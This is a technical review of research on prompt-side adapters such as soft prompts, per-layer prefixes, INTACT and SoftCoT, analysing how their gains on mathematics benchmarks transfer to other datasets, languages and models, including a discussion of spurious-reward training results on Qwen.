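Even the best memories spoil some answers. On AMC23, about 20% of the answers that the top five memories changed went from right to wrong. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, Llama scored 45% both on its own and with its best memory. Choosing the correct answer whenever either version had one would have raised the score to 55.4%. Although the two scores were equal, the memory must therefore have fixed about 52 answers and spoiled about 52 others. Some of these changes may be accidental, since even a harmless change to a prompt can alter how the model solves a problem.

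The value of such a memory depends on the system that decides when to use it. Both versions were right on 34.6% of the problems and exactly one was right on 20.8%. If the verifier picks the correct answer in a share p of the latter cases, the score is

34.6% + p × 20.8%

A verifier that is right 80% of the time would raise accuracy to 51.2%. One that picks at random would leave it at 45%, and one that is usually wrong would make the system worse than the frozen model.

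A verifier can also help without memories, by choosing between two ordinary answers from the frozen model. Dorovatas and colleagues tested this on the two smaller benchmarks. The table shows two versions of ELM, one that finds a memory by comparing input embeddings and one that compares the keys in every layer.

| Model and test | Frozen model | Frozen model, two answers and verifier | ELM, input embeddings | ELM, keys |
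|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 45% | – | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC23 | 20% | 25% | 26% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 67% | – | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC23 | 50% | 57% | 56% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 10% | 16% | 12% | 13% |

Over the four rows with this control, the frozen model with a verifier averages 25.6%, and the two versions of ELM average 25.2% and 26.7%. Most of the improvement on these tests could therefore come from the verifier. The gains on MATH-500 are the most reliable because of its size, but it lacks this control. Dorovatas and colleagues also don't compare ELM with a model whose weights they update after each problem, so the experiments don't measure how much forgetting the separate memories avoid.

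With each memory stored as a LoRA update instead, the system scored no better than the frozen model. On AMC23 with Qwen, three memories accounted for about 72% of all retrievals. In the earlier tests, one of them had no effect on overall accuracy, another improved a single answer, and the third made the model worse. The system rarely retrieved the useful memories, although the best LoRA memories had reached 62.5% on the same benchmark, against 50% for the frozen model.

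## Does an adapter help on datasets it was not trained on?

An adapter usually helps on datasets it was not trained on, but not by much. Adapters trained on grade-school arithmetic raise scores on other arithmetic datasets by up to 2.5 points. A prefix trained on English mathematics problems helps in most other languages, but not in the ones the model handles worst. On other kinds of reasoning, the gains range from about one point to more than twenty, and the largest came from training that also rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

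A small adapter could transfer better than full fine-tuning because it has less room to memorise the quirks of one dataset. A soft prompt of 16 vectors for a 3B model, for example, has fewer than 50,000 numbers. But it could also transfer worse, because training may use that limited capacity for whatever lowers the loss fastest, which is often the task's format. An adapter trained on GSM8K could learn to end every solution with a number, which is useless when the answer is one of four lettered options.

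### Early tests on question answering

Lester and colleagues tested this when they introduced prompt tuning. They adapted T5, an older Google model, to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, either by training a soft prompt or by tuning all the weights. Both versions did equally well on SQuAD. The researchers then tested both versions on six other question-answering datasets without further training. The soft prompt did better on four, by 12.5 points on questions from science textbooks and by about a point or less on the other three. Full tuning did slightly better on the remaining two, including DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic. The result supports the idea that a small adapter overfits less, but most of these questions only require finding a phrase in a passage.

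In *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2022), "transfer" means training a soft prompt on one task and then using it as the starting point for training a prompt on another. This often worked better than training the second prompt from scratch. The result shows that a prompt contains something reusable, but not that it helps on a new dataset without further training.

### Other arithmetic datasets

Tire and colleagues trained INTACT encoders on GSM8K-Aug, then tested them on three other datasets. SVAMP has 1,000 short word problems, and MultiArith has 600 that take several steps. GSM-Hard consists of the GSM8K test questions with larger numbers. The paper calls all three out-of-domain, but this overstates how much they differ from the training data, since they are all school arithmetic with numerical answers.

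| Model and dataset | Frozen | INTACT | LoRA, terse steps | LoRA, full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SVAMP | – | 59.8 ± 1.3 | 66.7 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM-Hard | – | 13.7 ± 0.3 | 15.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MultiArith | – | 89.9 ± 0.2 | 99.3 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mean | 52.2 | 54.5 ± 0.4 | 60.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SVAMP | 77.9 | 81.8 ± 0.9 | 71.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM-Hard | 26.2 | 27.0 ± 0.7 | 17.0 | 30.3 |
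| Llama-3.2-3B, MultiArith | 95.5 | 97.7 ± 0.3 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mean | 66.5 | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 62.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | – | 84.6 ± 1.1 | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | – | 33.4 ± 1.3 | 26.5 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiArith | – | 98.4 ± 0.6 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mean | 69.6 | 72.1 ± 0.7 | 67.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SVAMP | – | 85.5 ± 0.1 | 76.2 | 86.8 |
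| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM-Hard | – | 41.4 ± 1.1 | 34.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MultiArith | – | 98.5 ± 0.6 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mean | 74.6 | 75.1 ± 0.5 | 69.5 | 76.5 |

The scores are percentages, and the spread is across three encoders. For the frozen Llama models, the mean comes from whichever of two prompt formats scored higher, the bare question or the chat format. Qwen2.5-3B has only a bare-question score. The paper gives frozen-model scores on each dataset only for Llama-3.2-3B. Those scores come from a separate run with a higher token limit, but their mean is also 66.5%.

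INTACT raises the mean by 2.3 points at 1B and 3B, 2.5 at 8B, and 0.5 on Qwen2.5-3B. On Qwen2.5-3B, results also vary by 0.5 points between encoders. With the same choice of prompts, the gains on GSM8K were 1.4, 3.5, 5.2 and 2.1 points, respectively. Averaged over the four models, the gain in the mean was about three-fifths of the gain on GSM8K.

Tire and colleagues report a much larger gain at 8B, 18.2 points, because they compare INTACT with the frozen model on the bare question, where the frozen model rarely stops writing. As a control, they gave the 8B model vectors built for a different question, and its mean score was 64.5%, still 10.6 points above the frozen model's 53.9%. Vectors for the wrong question can't help with the calculation, so more than half of the gain must come from some general effect, probably stopping sooner.

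On the three larger models, LoRA trained on terse steps scored 2.6 to 5.1 points below the frozen model. The same LoRA models also lost 2.8 to 4.3 points on GSM8K itself, so the cause was evidently their terse style, which lowered accuracy wherever writing more would have helped, rather than a failure to transfer. On Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose on MultiArith, where the sums are easy, and fell from 26.2% to 17.0% on GSM-Hard. LoRA trained on full solutions beat INTACT's mean on all four models, by 1.2 to 1.7 points, though its training data also covered science and code.

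None of these baselines changes all the weights. The IMAX experiments included full fine-tuning, which does, and after training on MATH it also had higher average accuracy on GSM8K than the soft prompts.

### Another language

Adapters can also be tested on the same task in a different language. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (A, Sen and colleagues, 2025) trained adapters on English examples only and tested them in more than 35 languages. Its main model was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

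The per-layer prefix had ten positions in 30 of the 32 layers. Each position had one trained vector per layer, from which the frozen matrices computed both the key and the value, so the total was 10 × 30 × 4,096 = 1.23 million parameters. They compared it with soft prompts, LoRA and LLaMA-Adapter, a variant of the prefix with a trained gate g:

new output = old output + tanh(g) × (weighted average of the prefix values)

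The gate starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first, which makes training more stable. The formula also keeps the text's full contribution, much as PrefixMemory-Tuning does.

In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in XQuAD, it answers a question with a phrase from a passage. MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems translated into other languages. The adapters tested on it were trained on GSM8K's English training problems, and the test prompts also included eight worked examples. The table gives accuracy for XNLI and MGSM. For XQuAD, it gives an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

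| Method | XNLI, 15 languages | XQuAD, 12 languages | MGSM, English | MGSM, seven other languages | MGSM, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 49.9 | 65.0 | 50.4 | 26.6 | 14.0 |
| Soft prompt | 60.1 | 33.6 | – | – | – |
| Per-layer prefix | 78.7 | 78.1 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 10.0 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 78.5 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 36.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 |
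| LoRA, rank 128 | 76.7 | 76.0 | – | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 37.7 | – | – | – |

The seven languages are Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Over all eleven languages in MGSM, the frozen model averages 25.3%, rank-4 LoRA 19.3%, LLaMA-Adapter 25.7% and the prefix 29.5%.

On MGSM, the prefix raised accuracy more in seven other languages (7.8 points) than in English (2.4 points, or six questions). In German, accuracy rose from 26.0% to 41.2%. Perhaps the model reasons better in English, and training on English solutions makes it reason in English even when the question is in German. Checking the language of its solutions would test this. In Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, the frozen model's three weakest languages, the prefix lowered accuracy by four points on average. A and colleagues conclude that prefix tuning may not transfer well to complex reasoning without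 some data in the target language.

LoRA did worse than the frozen model on MGSM, but the problem was in its training rather than in transfer between languages, because it also lost 13.6 points in English, the language of its training data. The learning rate listed for these experiments, 0.003, is 300 times the rate for full fine-tuning, and even the lowest rate tried was 30 times as high. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. The MGSM results therefore show that a prefix trained on mathematics in one language can help in another, but they don't show that it helps more than a well-trained LoRA would.

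On the other two tests, XNLI and XQuAD, most of the prefix's advantage over rank-4 LoRA was already present in English, the training language. The prefix led on XNLI by 3.6 points in English and by an average of 4.3 points in the other languages. On XQuAD it led by 4.0 points both in English and in the other languages. The prefix had therefore learned the task better, not just transferred it better. Raising LoRA's rank to 128 cut the lead roughly in half on both tests.

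The soft prompt's poor XQuAD score has the same explanation. It scored 54.5 in English, while the frozen model scored 79.3, so its training had failed even without a change of language. Soft prompts did much better on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, where they beat rank-4 LoRA in most of the languages the paper lists. In Russian, for instance, the soft prompt scored 86.1%, LoRA 81.0% and the prefix 88.1%.

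Full fine-tuning averaged 37.7 on XQuAD, far below the frozen model's 65.0. It scored 84.7 in English, better than the frozen model, so it had learned the task. It scored between 42 and 62 in the other languages written in the Latin alphabet, but below 23 in Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Hindi, Russian and Thai. The model may have started to answer in English. That would explain the pattern, because names and numbers would still match the correct answers in German or Spanish, but names would not match in Greek. A and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting. They lacked the computing power to test more than one set of training settings for full fine-tuning, and say they don't claim that it is inherently weaker. They didn't test full fine-tuning on MGSM.

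The longest prefix scored lowest on XNLI, which bears on the argument about capacity. Prefixes of 5, 10 and 20 positions averaged 77.8%, 78.7% and 76.0%, respectively. The longest may have fitted the English data too closely, as Berthon and colleagues' longer neologisms seemed to do, but the evidence is weak because each length was run only once.

### SoftCoT on date questions

Xu and colleagues tested SoftCoT's transfer on Date Understanding, a set of 250 multiple-choice questions that ask for a date given some clues. The set has no training examples, so they trained the projection on "other similar datasets", which they don't name. It is therefore unclear how much the test differs from the training data.

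| Model | Frozen model | Text hint | SoftCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.40 ± 2.40 | 58.24 ± 3.56 | 59.04 ± 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.40 ± 2.26 | 67.04 ± 2.84 | 67.52 ± 2.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.32 ± 2.32 | 80.56 ± 1.15 | 85.60 ± 0.57 |

With 250 questions, the frozen Llama model's score has a standard error of

√(0.544 × 0.456 / 250) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. For the two Qwen models it is 3.0 and 2.5 points. The spreads in the table come from five runs on the same questions, so they don't include this error.

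Llama gains 4.6 points with SoftCoT, or about 12 questions. Over five runs, this is unlikely to be only luck in sampling the answers. But Llama gains 3.8 points with the untrained text hint, just two questions fewer. The improvement probably came from having a hint at all, and there is no sign that the trained projection added anything. Qwen2.5-7B gains 1.1 points, or about three questions, which is too few to show any effect.

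The only good evidence of transfer is on Qwen3-8B, where SoftCoT gains 5.3 points and the text hint gains almost nothing. But that gain is about 13 questions out of 250, all of a single type. If SoftCoT and the frozen model differed on 40 of the 250, a net gain of 13 would be about two standard errors. With voting among ten solutions, SoftCoT's lead shrank to 2.6 points. Xu and colleagues didn't test LoRA or full fine-tuning on these questions.

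### From mathematics and science to common sense

In a separate experiment, Tire and colleagues trained one INTACT encoder for Llama-3.2-3B on 12,000 examples from the Llama-Nemotron mixture, which is 64% mathematics, 21% science and 14% code. They tested it on twelve benchmarks. Four cover mathematics and five cover science, so these nine contain new questions on subjects that were in the training data. The other three cover common sense, which is a new subject. ECQA contains everyday questions with five options, SocialIQA contains questions about how people would act or feel in a situation, and HellaSwag is the test of plausible continuations.

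| Benchmarks | Frozen | Constant soft prompt | INTACT Stage 1 | INTACT Stage 2 | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, mean of 4 | 68.8 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 73.6 |
| Science, mean of 5 | 57.4 | 64.6 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 74.6 |
| Commonsense, mean of 3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 55.4 |
| ECQA | 52.6 | – | 58.5 | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| SocialIQA | 42.9 | – | 50.3 | 64.3 | 46.7 |
| HellaSwag | 32.4 | – | 39.0 | 56.2 | 52.5 |

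The constant soft prompt went through both training stages. Each trained system is a single checkpoint, so the spread between runs is unknown.

INTACT gains 19.0 points on common sense, far more than on mathematics. The subject was new, but the model had already trained on the answer format. A quarter of the Stage 2 questions were science questions that rewarded the model for choosing the correct letter, and all three commonsense benchmarks also use lettered answers. About two-thirds of the gain, 12.3 points, came in Stage 2.

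The frozen model's scores are also suspiciously low. On HellaSwag it scored 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%, and wrote 776 tokens per question. With INTACT it used 60 tokens per question, including the 16 vectors. The scoring program could find an answer in nearly all of the frozen model's output, so missing answers don't explain the difference in scores. But the model again received no chat format, and on Llama-3.1-8B the chat format alone had closed most of the gap on arithmetic. Repeating the commonsense tests with the chat format would show how much of the 19-point difference comes from better reasoning.

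On common sense, INTACT was 6.1 points behind LoRA after Stage 1, when both had been trained on written solutions, and 6.2 points ahead after further training with rewards. LoRA was not trained with rewards, so INTACT's final lead may be due to the training objective rather than to freezing the weights. Almost all of the lead comes from SocialIQA, where INTACT is 17.6 points ahead. Across the other two benchmarks, the two methods are within half a point of each other.

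The constant soft prompt, a control that uses the same vectors for every question, nearly matched INTACT in mathematics but gained only 5.9 points on common sense, 13.1 fewer than INTACT. The soft prompt had about 49,000 parameters and INTACT's encoder had 107 million, so a smaller adapter doesn't always transfer better. INTACT computes its vectors from the question, so they can adjust to a new kind of question, unlike the fixed prompt.

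### The missing comparison with full fine-tuning

The ideal experiment would train a prompt-side adapter and a fully fine-tuned model on the same data, then test both on several kinds of reasoning absent from that data. No 2026 study appears to have done all of this, though a few come close. The search was limited and could have missed one.

Gupta and colleagues trained a prefix and fully fine-tuned a model on the same solutions, then tested both on GPQA-Diamond, where the prefix did at least as well. But this is one small benchmark, and their training data included physics, which GPQA-Diamond also tests.

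Zhang and colleagues tested on more domains. They trained four soft prompts for a frozen 4B model, one each for mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, to imitate four models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. They then placed all four prompts in the input together and tested the model on six benchmarks outside those domains. Two of these, BBEH and FinQA, measure reasoning. BBEH is a collection of difficult puzzles, and FinQA asks for calculations based on financial reports. The other four cover refusals, truthfulness, tool use and general knowledge.

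| Method | BBEH | FinQA | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 11.1 | 66.3 | 50.3 |
| Four soft prompts | 25.8 | 72.5 | 56.6 |
| Four LoRA updates, added together | 23.0 | 70.9 | 53.8 |
| Weights of the four RL-trained models, merged | 25.6 | 70.9 | 54.1 |
| One full model, taught by all four | 23.9 | 70.8 | 53.5 |

Every method more than doubled the BBEH score and raised the FinQA score by at least 4.5 points. The ability to handle new reasoning problems evidently came from the four RL-trained models, and where each method stored it made little difference. The soft prompts led by only 0.2 points on BBEH and 1.6 on FinQA. Their larger lead in the overall mean comes mostly from tool use and refusals. Only the LoRA updates were trained on the same solutions as the prompts, so the comparison with the two full models doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the weights.

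The same experiments also compare a single soft prompt with a fully fine-tuned model. Both learned instruction-following from the same set of training questions, the fully fine-tuned model through rewards and the prompt from that model's correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that neither had trained for, the frozen model scored 58.61% alone and 62.57% with the prompt, while the fully fine-tuned model scored 52.69%. This is the clearest case of a prompt-side adapter improving performance on an unfamiliar task where full fine-tuning reduced it. However, the result covers only one pair of domains, and the difference in training signal could explain it.

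Full fine-tuning can transfer well to new datasets. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on artificial logic and number puzzles and tested them on problems in ordinary language, such as detective stories and fact-checking. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and two methods that add new layers or parts of layers, but no prompt-side adapter. Accuracy on the ordinary-language problems rose by up to 14.6 points. When Llama was trained on puzzles that require working backwards to a likely cause, full fine-tuning gave the best average of the four methods, 56.79%. Adding a prefix and a soft prompt to this experiment would provide most of the missing comparison with prompt-side adapters.

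## Do the methods, or the trained adapters, carry over to other models?

Most of the methods have also worked when researchers trained new adapters on a second model, although the gains vary a great deal. Moving a trained adapter to another model works much less well. A soft prompt moved unchanged between separately pre-trained models is almost useless. On a simple recall task, a method that translates the prompt for the new model reaches a little over half the accuracy of training a prompt directly on that model.

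### Retraining the same recipe

The table shows how many points each method added to the frozen model's accuracy. The INTACT gains on Llama use the better of the two prompt formats for the frozen model. Zhang and colleagues fitted the distilled soft prompts to solutions from models trained by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Test | Llama | Qwen | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftCoT | GSM8K | 1.4 (3.1-8B) | 2.1 (2.5-7B), 0.6 (3-8B) | – |
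| SoftCoT | AQuA | 1.7 (3.1-8B) | 7.9 (2.5-7B), 5.0 (3-8B) | – |
| INTACT | GSM8K | 1.4 (3.2-1B), 3.5 (3.2-3B), 5.2 (3.1-8B) | 2.1 (2.5-3B) | – |
| Dynamic Prompt Corruption | GSM8K | 12.4 (2-13B), 2.7 (3-8B) | – | 13.2 (Mistral-7B) |
| IMAX | MATH-500, Avg@4 | – | 9.5 (2.5-1.5B), 20.5 (3-4B), 7.4 (3-8B) | – |
| Distilled soft prompts | Mathematics | – | 18.6 (3-Swallow-8B) | 17.2 (OLMo-3-7B), 13.1 (GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B) |
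| ReasonCACHE | GSM8K, MATH | tested on 2-7B | – | – |
| ReasonCACHE | GPQA-Diamond, AIME | – | tested on 2.5-7B | – |

Every gain in the table is positive, but gains in points are hard to compare when the frozen models start from different scores. SoftCoT gained 1.4 points on Llama but only 0.6 on Qwen3-8B, which started at 91.86% and had few errors left to correct. It removed 7% of the frozen model's errors on Llama, 13% on Qwen2.5 and 8% on Qwen3. Over all five of its datasets, the average gain was 2.3 points on Llama, 4.8 on Qwen2.5 and 2.3 on Qwen3. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method on models larger than about 8 billion parameters.

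The model's family may matter less than its starting accuracy. With Dynamic Prompt Corruption, the two Llama models differ by almost ten points, while Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B are within a point of each other. Those two had the lowest starting accuracy, but their prompts were also initialized from text instead of random numbers. Fan and colleagues set different thresholds for flagging suspect answers after comparing many examples from several datasets and models. Anyone applying the method to a new model would probably have to set the thresholds again as well as repeat the training.

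INTACT is a cleaner test of whether a method carries over to other models, because Tire and colleagues trained a new encoder for each model but kept the design, objectives and number of output vectors (16) the same. The distilled soft prompts were tested on the widest range of model families and gave large gains in all of them.

ReasonCACHE provides no comparison between families, because Gupta and colleagues changed the tests and the training data along with the model.

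### Why results on Qwen alone are weak evidence

IMAX has been tested only on Qwen models, which can improve in mathematics even when their training rewards are meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. They used the DeepScaleR problems in every run and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
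|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required LaTeX box | 13.8 |

For the third row, they selected questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded that answer. For the coin toss, they also tried reward probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7. These led to similar improvements at different speeds. A probability of zero made all the rewards identical and, as expected, changed nothing.

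Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clip, which limits how far a single step can change a token's probability. Without the clip, the pushes from random rewards should cancel out on average. If the limit is 20%, the clip never blocks an upward push on a token with a probability of 0.9, because a 20% rise would take it to 1.08, which is impossible. It does block downward pushes once the probability has fallen below 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.1, the clip blocks upward pushes above 0.12 and downward pushes below 0.08. On balance, random rewards therefore make the model's likely choices even more likely.

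Training with spurious rewards helps if the model's usual habits are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training, the share with code rose above 90%.

The switch to code can't explain the whole gain, however. The figures above imply a starting accuracy of

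0.65 × 60.9% + 0.35 × 28.0% ≈ 49.4%

If the model had written code every time, with the same accuracy as before, it would have reached 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards added 21.4 points, so almost half of the improvement must have come from something else.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiments on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models (1.5B and 7B) improved clearly with every reward except the random one. On the Llama 3 and OLMo2 models, spurious rewards almost never helped and sometimes lowered accuracy, though both OLMo2 models improved substantially when rewarded for correct answers. Reinforcement learning can therefore help models other than Qwen, but a large gain on Qwen is weak evidence that the training signal was good.

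Other researchers explain the Qwen gains differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's predictions, or how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training leads the model to recall answers it had already memorised. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but that rule alone can't distinguish recall from better reasoning.

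The AIME results give some support to the memorisation explanation. On the 2024 problems, wrong-answer and random rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct-answer rewards. On the 2025 problems, which were written after all the models' training data had been collected, the weaker rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

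Changing the prompt can have almost as large an effect as training on random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. This is a problem for prompt-side adapters because a soft prompt could beat the default prompt on this model by a wide margin merely by changing the input, without containing anything useful about mathematics.

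Xu and colleagues tested whether extra input positions alone could improve performance. As a control for SoftCoT, they added 4 to 24 untrained placeholder tokens to the prompt and reported the best result. The average score over the five datasets rose by only 0.3 points on both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SoftCoT's larger gain on Qwen2.5 therefore doesn't come from the extra positions alone.

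In a critique of *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat another baseline, worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

Results from training without correct answers are the most exposed to this problem. Shao and colleagues tested TTRL, an existing method that rewards agreement with the majority answer and trains on the test questions themselves. TTRL matched training on correct answers for Qwen models but often brought no gain on other model families. Vakada and colleagues trained their label-free steering vectors in much the same way, so the vectors' large gains on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B might not appear on Llama or OLMo.

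IMAX bases its rewards on correct answers, so they are informative. But its soft prompts may still work partly because they bring out behaviors that are unusually easy to elicit in Qwen. It is unclear how strongly this applies to IMAX, because two of its three models are from the Qwen3 series, which Shao and colleagues did not include. Training the same soft prompts on an OLMo model, or on Qwen with random rewards, would help settle the question.

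### Why a trained adapter does not fit another model

The first obstacle to moving a per-layer prefix is its shape. A position in a Llama-3.1-8B prefix has 65,536 numbers, spread over 32 layers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and its four key-value heads make the keys and values only 512 wide, so each position has room for

28 × 2 × 512 = 28,672 numbers

Making the Llama prefix fit Qwen would mean discarding more than half of its numbers, with no principled way to choose which. A soft prompt has the same problem, though a smaller share would be discarded, since each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers for Llama and 3,584 for Qwen.

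Equal shapes would not be enough for a trained adapter to carry over, because the individual numbers in a vector have no fixed meaning. If we copied a model, swapped the first two numbers in every embedding and hidden state, and rearranged the weights to match, the copy would give exactly the same answers as the original. But a soft prompt trained for the original would have its first two numbers in the wrong places for the copy. Models pre-trained separately differ by far more than one swap.

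In *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, Wu, Wu and Mou (2023) measured how badly trained soft vectors carry over to other models. They used BERT and RoBERTa, older and much smaller models that predict missing words. The task was to complete facts such as Dante's place of birth, with 41 types of fact and up to 1,000 examples of each. For each type, they trained five soft vectors and placed them after the subject's name.

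The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa both use vectors of 768 numbers, so a prompt trained on one fits into the other. RoBERTa answered 0.11% of the questions correctly with a BERT prompt, compared with 46.24% with its own. BERT answered 0.12% correctly with a RoBERTa prompt, compared with 50.56% with its own. The large versions, which both use vectors of 1,024 numbers, did slightly better with each other's prompts, at 6.27% from BERT to RoBERTa and 0.49% from RoBERTa to BERT.

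### Translating a soft prompt

One remedy is to train a projector, a network that converts vectors for one model into vectors for another, as Su and colleagues (2022) did in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*. According to Wu and colleagues, a projector has to be trained either on pairs of prompts already trained on both models or on the task itself with the receiving model. It also works for only one pair of models. SoftCoT's linear layer also converts vectors between models, but training it is part of adapting the larger model and doesn't replace that step.

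Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid training on the receiving model. Their method relies on words that both vocabularies contain. If a is the embedding of a shared word and v is a prompt vector, the cosine cos(v, a) measures how closely the two point in the same direction. With k shared words, the method describes v by the list

r(v) = (cos(v, a_1), …, cos(v, a_k))

The list has the same length for every model, whatever its embedding size. The method then searches for a vector v′ in the receiving model whose list r′(v′), computed with that model's embeddings of the same words, is as close as possible to r(v). For example, if a vector in RoBERTa points towards "born" and "city" and away from "salary", the method looks for a vector in BERT with the same pattern.

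Cosines ignore length, so a last step rescales the new vectors to match the mean and spread of the receiving model's word embeddings. This improved accuracy significantly when the two models differed. Wu and colleagues used 8,192 shared words. Results were worst with 512 and slightly worse with all 17,230 than with 8,192, perhaps because rare words have less reliable embeddings.

The table shows the percentage of facts completed correctly with prompts trained on RoBERTa-base and moved to five other models. ALBERT is a third model of the same kind, but Wu and colleagues only moved prompts to it, not from it. They trained their baseline projector on shared words alone, without the task training or paired prompts that Su and colleagues used, so it doesn't fully test Su and colleagues' approach.

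| Receiving model | Hand-written prompt | Projector | Shared-word method | Trained on the receiving model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.64 | 23.46 | 31.33 | 50.56 |
| BERT-large | 32.22 | 17.46 | 27.52 | 51.97 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.59 | 20.16 | 25.09 | 41.06 |
| ALBERT-base | 18.63 | 11.63 | 26.11 | 42.98 |
| ALBERT-large | 24.44 | 14.44 | 24.72 | 43.78 |

The shared-word method scores 16 to 24 points lower than training directly on the receiving model, averaging 27.0% compared with 46.1%. It does transfer something about the task, since random vectors score zero, but its average is only about a point higher than the 25.9% from a hand-written prompt.

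Wu and colleagues state that prompts from both base models beat the hand-written ones. Their table supports this for RoBERTa-base, whose prompts do better on four of the five recipient models, but BERT-base's prompts do better only on ALBERT-base.

Encoding a prompt and then searching for it in the same model lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, so the method itself loses very little information. Most of the loss in transfer must therefore come from differences between the models. A prompt vector that is useful in RoBERTa may have no equivalent in BERT with the same pattern of cosines.

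Prompts trained on larger models transferred less well. Those from RoBERTa-large scored between 2.9% and 12.5% on the other models, far below those from RoBERTa-base. Wu and colleagues suggest that a large model has many different prompts that work equally well, so the one that training finds is more specific to that model. Matching BERT-base and RoBERTa-base at once raised accuracy by 1.0 point on ALBERT-base and 1.8 points on ALBERT-large, compared with the better of the two alone.

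Recalling a one-word fact is much simpler than writing a correct solution of several hundred tokens, where a small disturbance early on can spoil the rest. The method also applies only to soft prompts, because it compares vectors with word embeddings at the input. A per-layer prefix would need comparable reference points in every layer and a way to match one model's 32 layers with another's 28.

### Moving reasoning vectors within a family

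Transfer should be easier between closely related models. Developers usually make the instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of a model by training the base version further, so much of the original geometry may survive. Sinii and colleagues tested this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* with steering vectors, which are not prompt-side adapters. They inserted vectors trained for one model, unchanged, into a related model with the same depth and hidden size.

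The table gives mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, with randomly sampled answers. "Own" marks vectors trained on the model in that row.

| Receiving model | No vectors | Base model's vectors | Instruct model's vectors | Math model's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 22.7 (own) | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 (own) | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 | 16.1 | 34.1 (own) |
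| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 36.4 (own) | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 (own) | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 42.8 (own) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 9.2 (own) | 3.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 (own) | – |

Sinii and colleagues measure success as the share of the model's own gain that the borrowed vectors achieve:

(score with borrowed vectors − score without) / (score with own vectors − score without)

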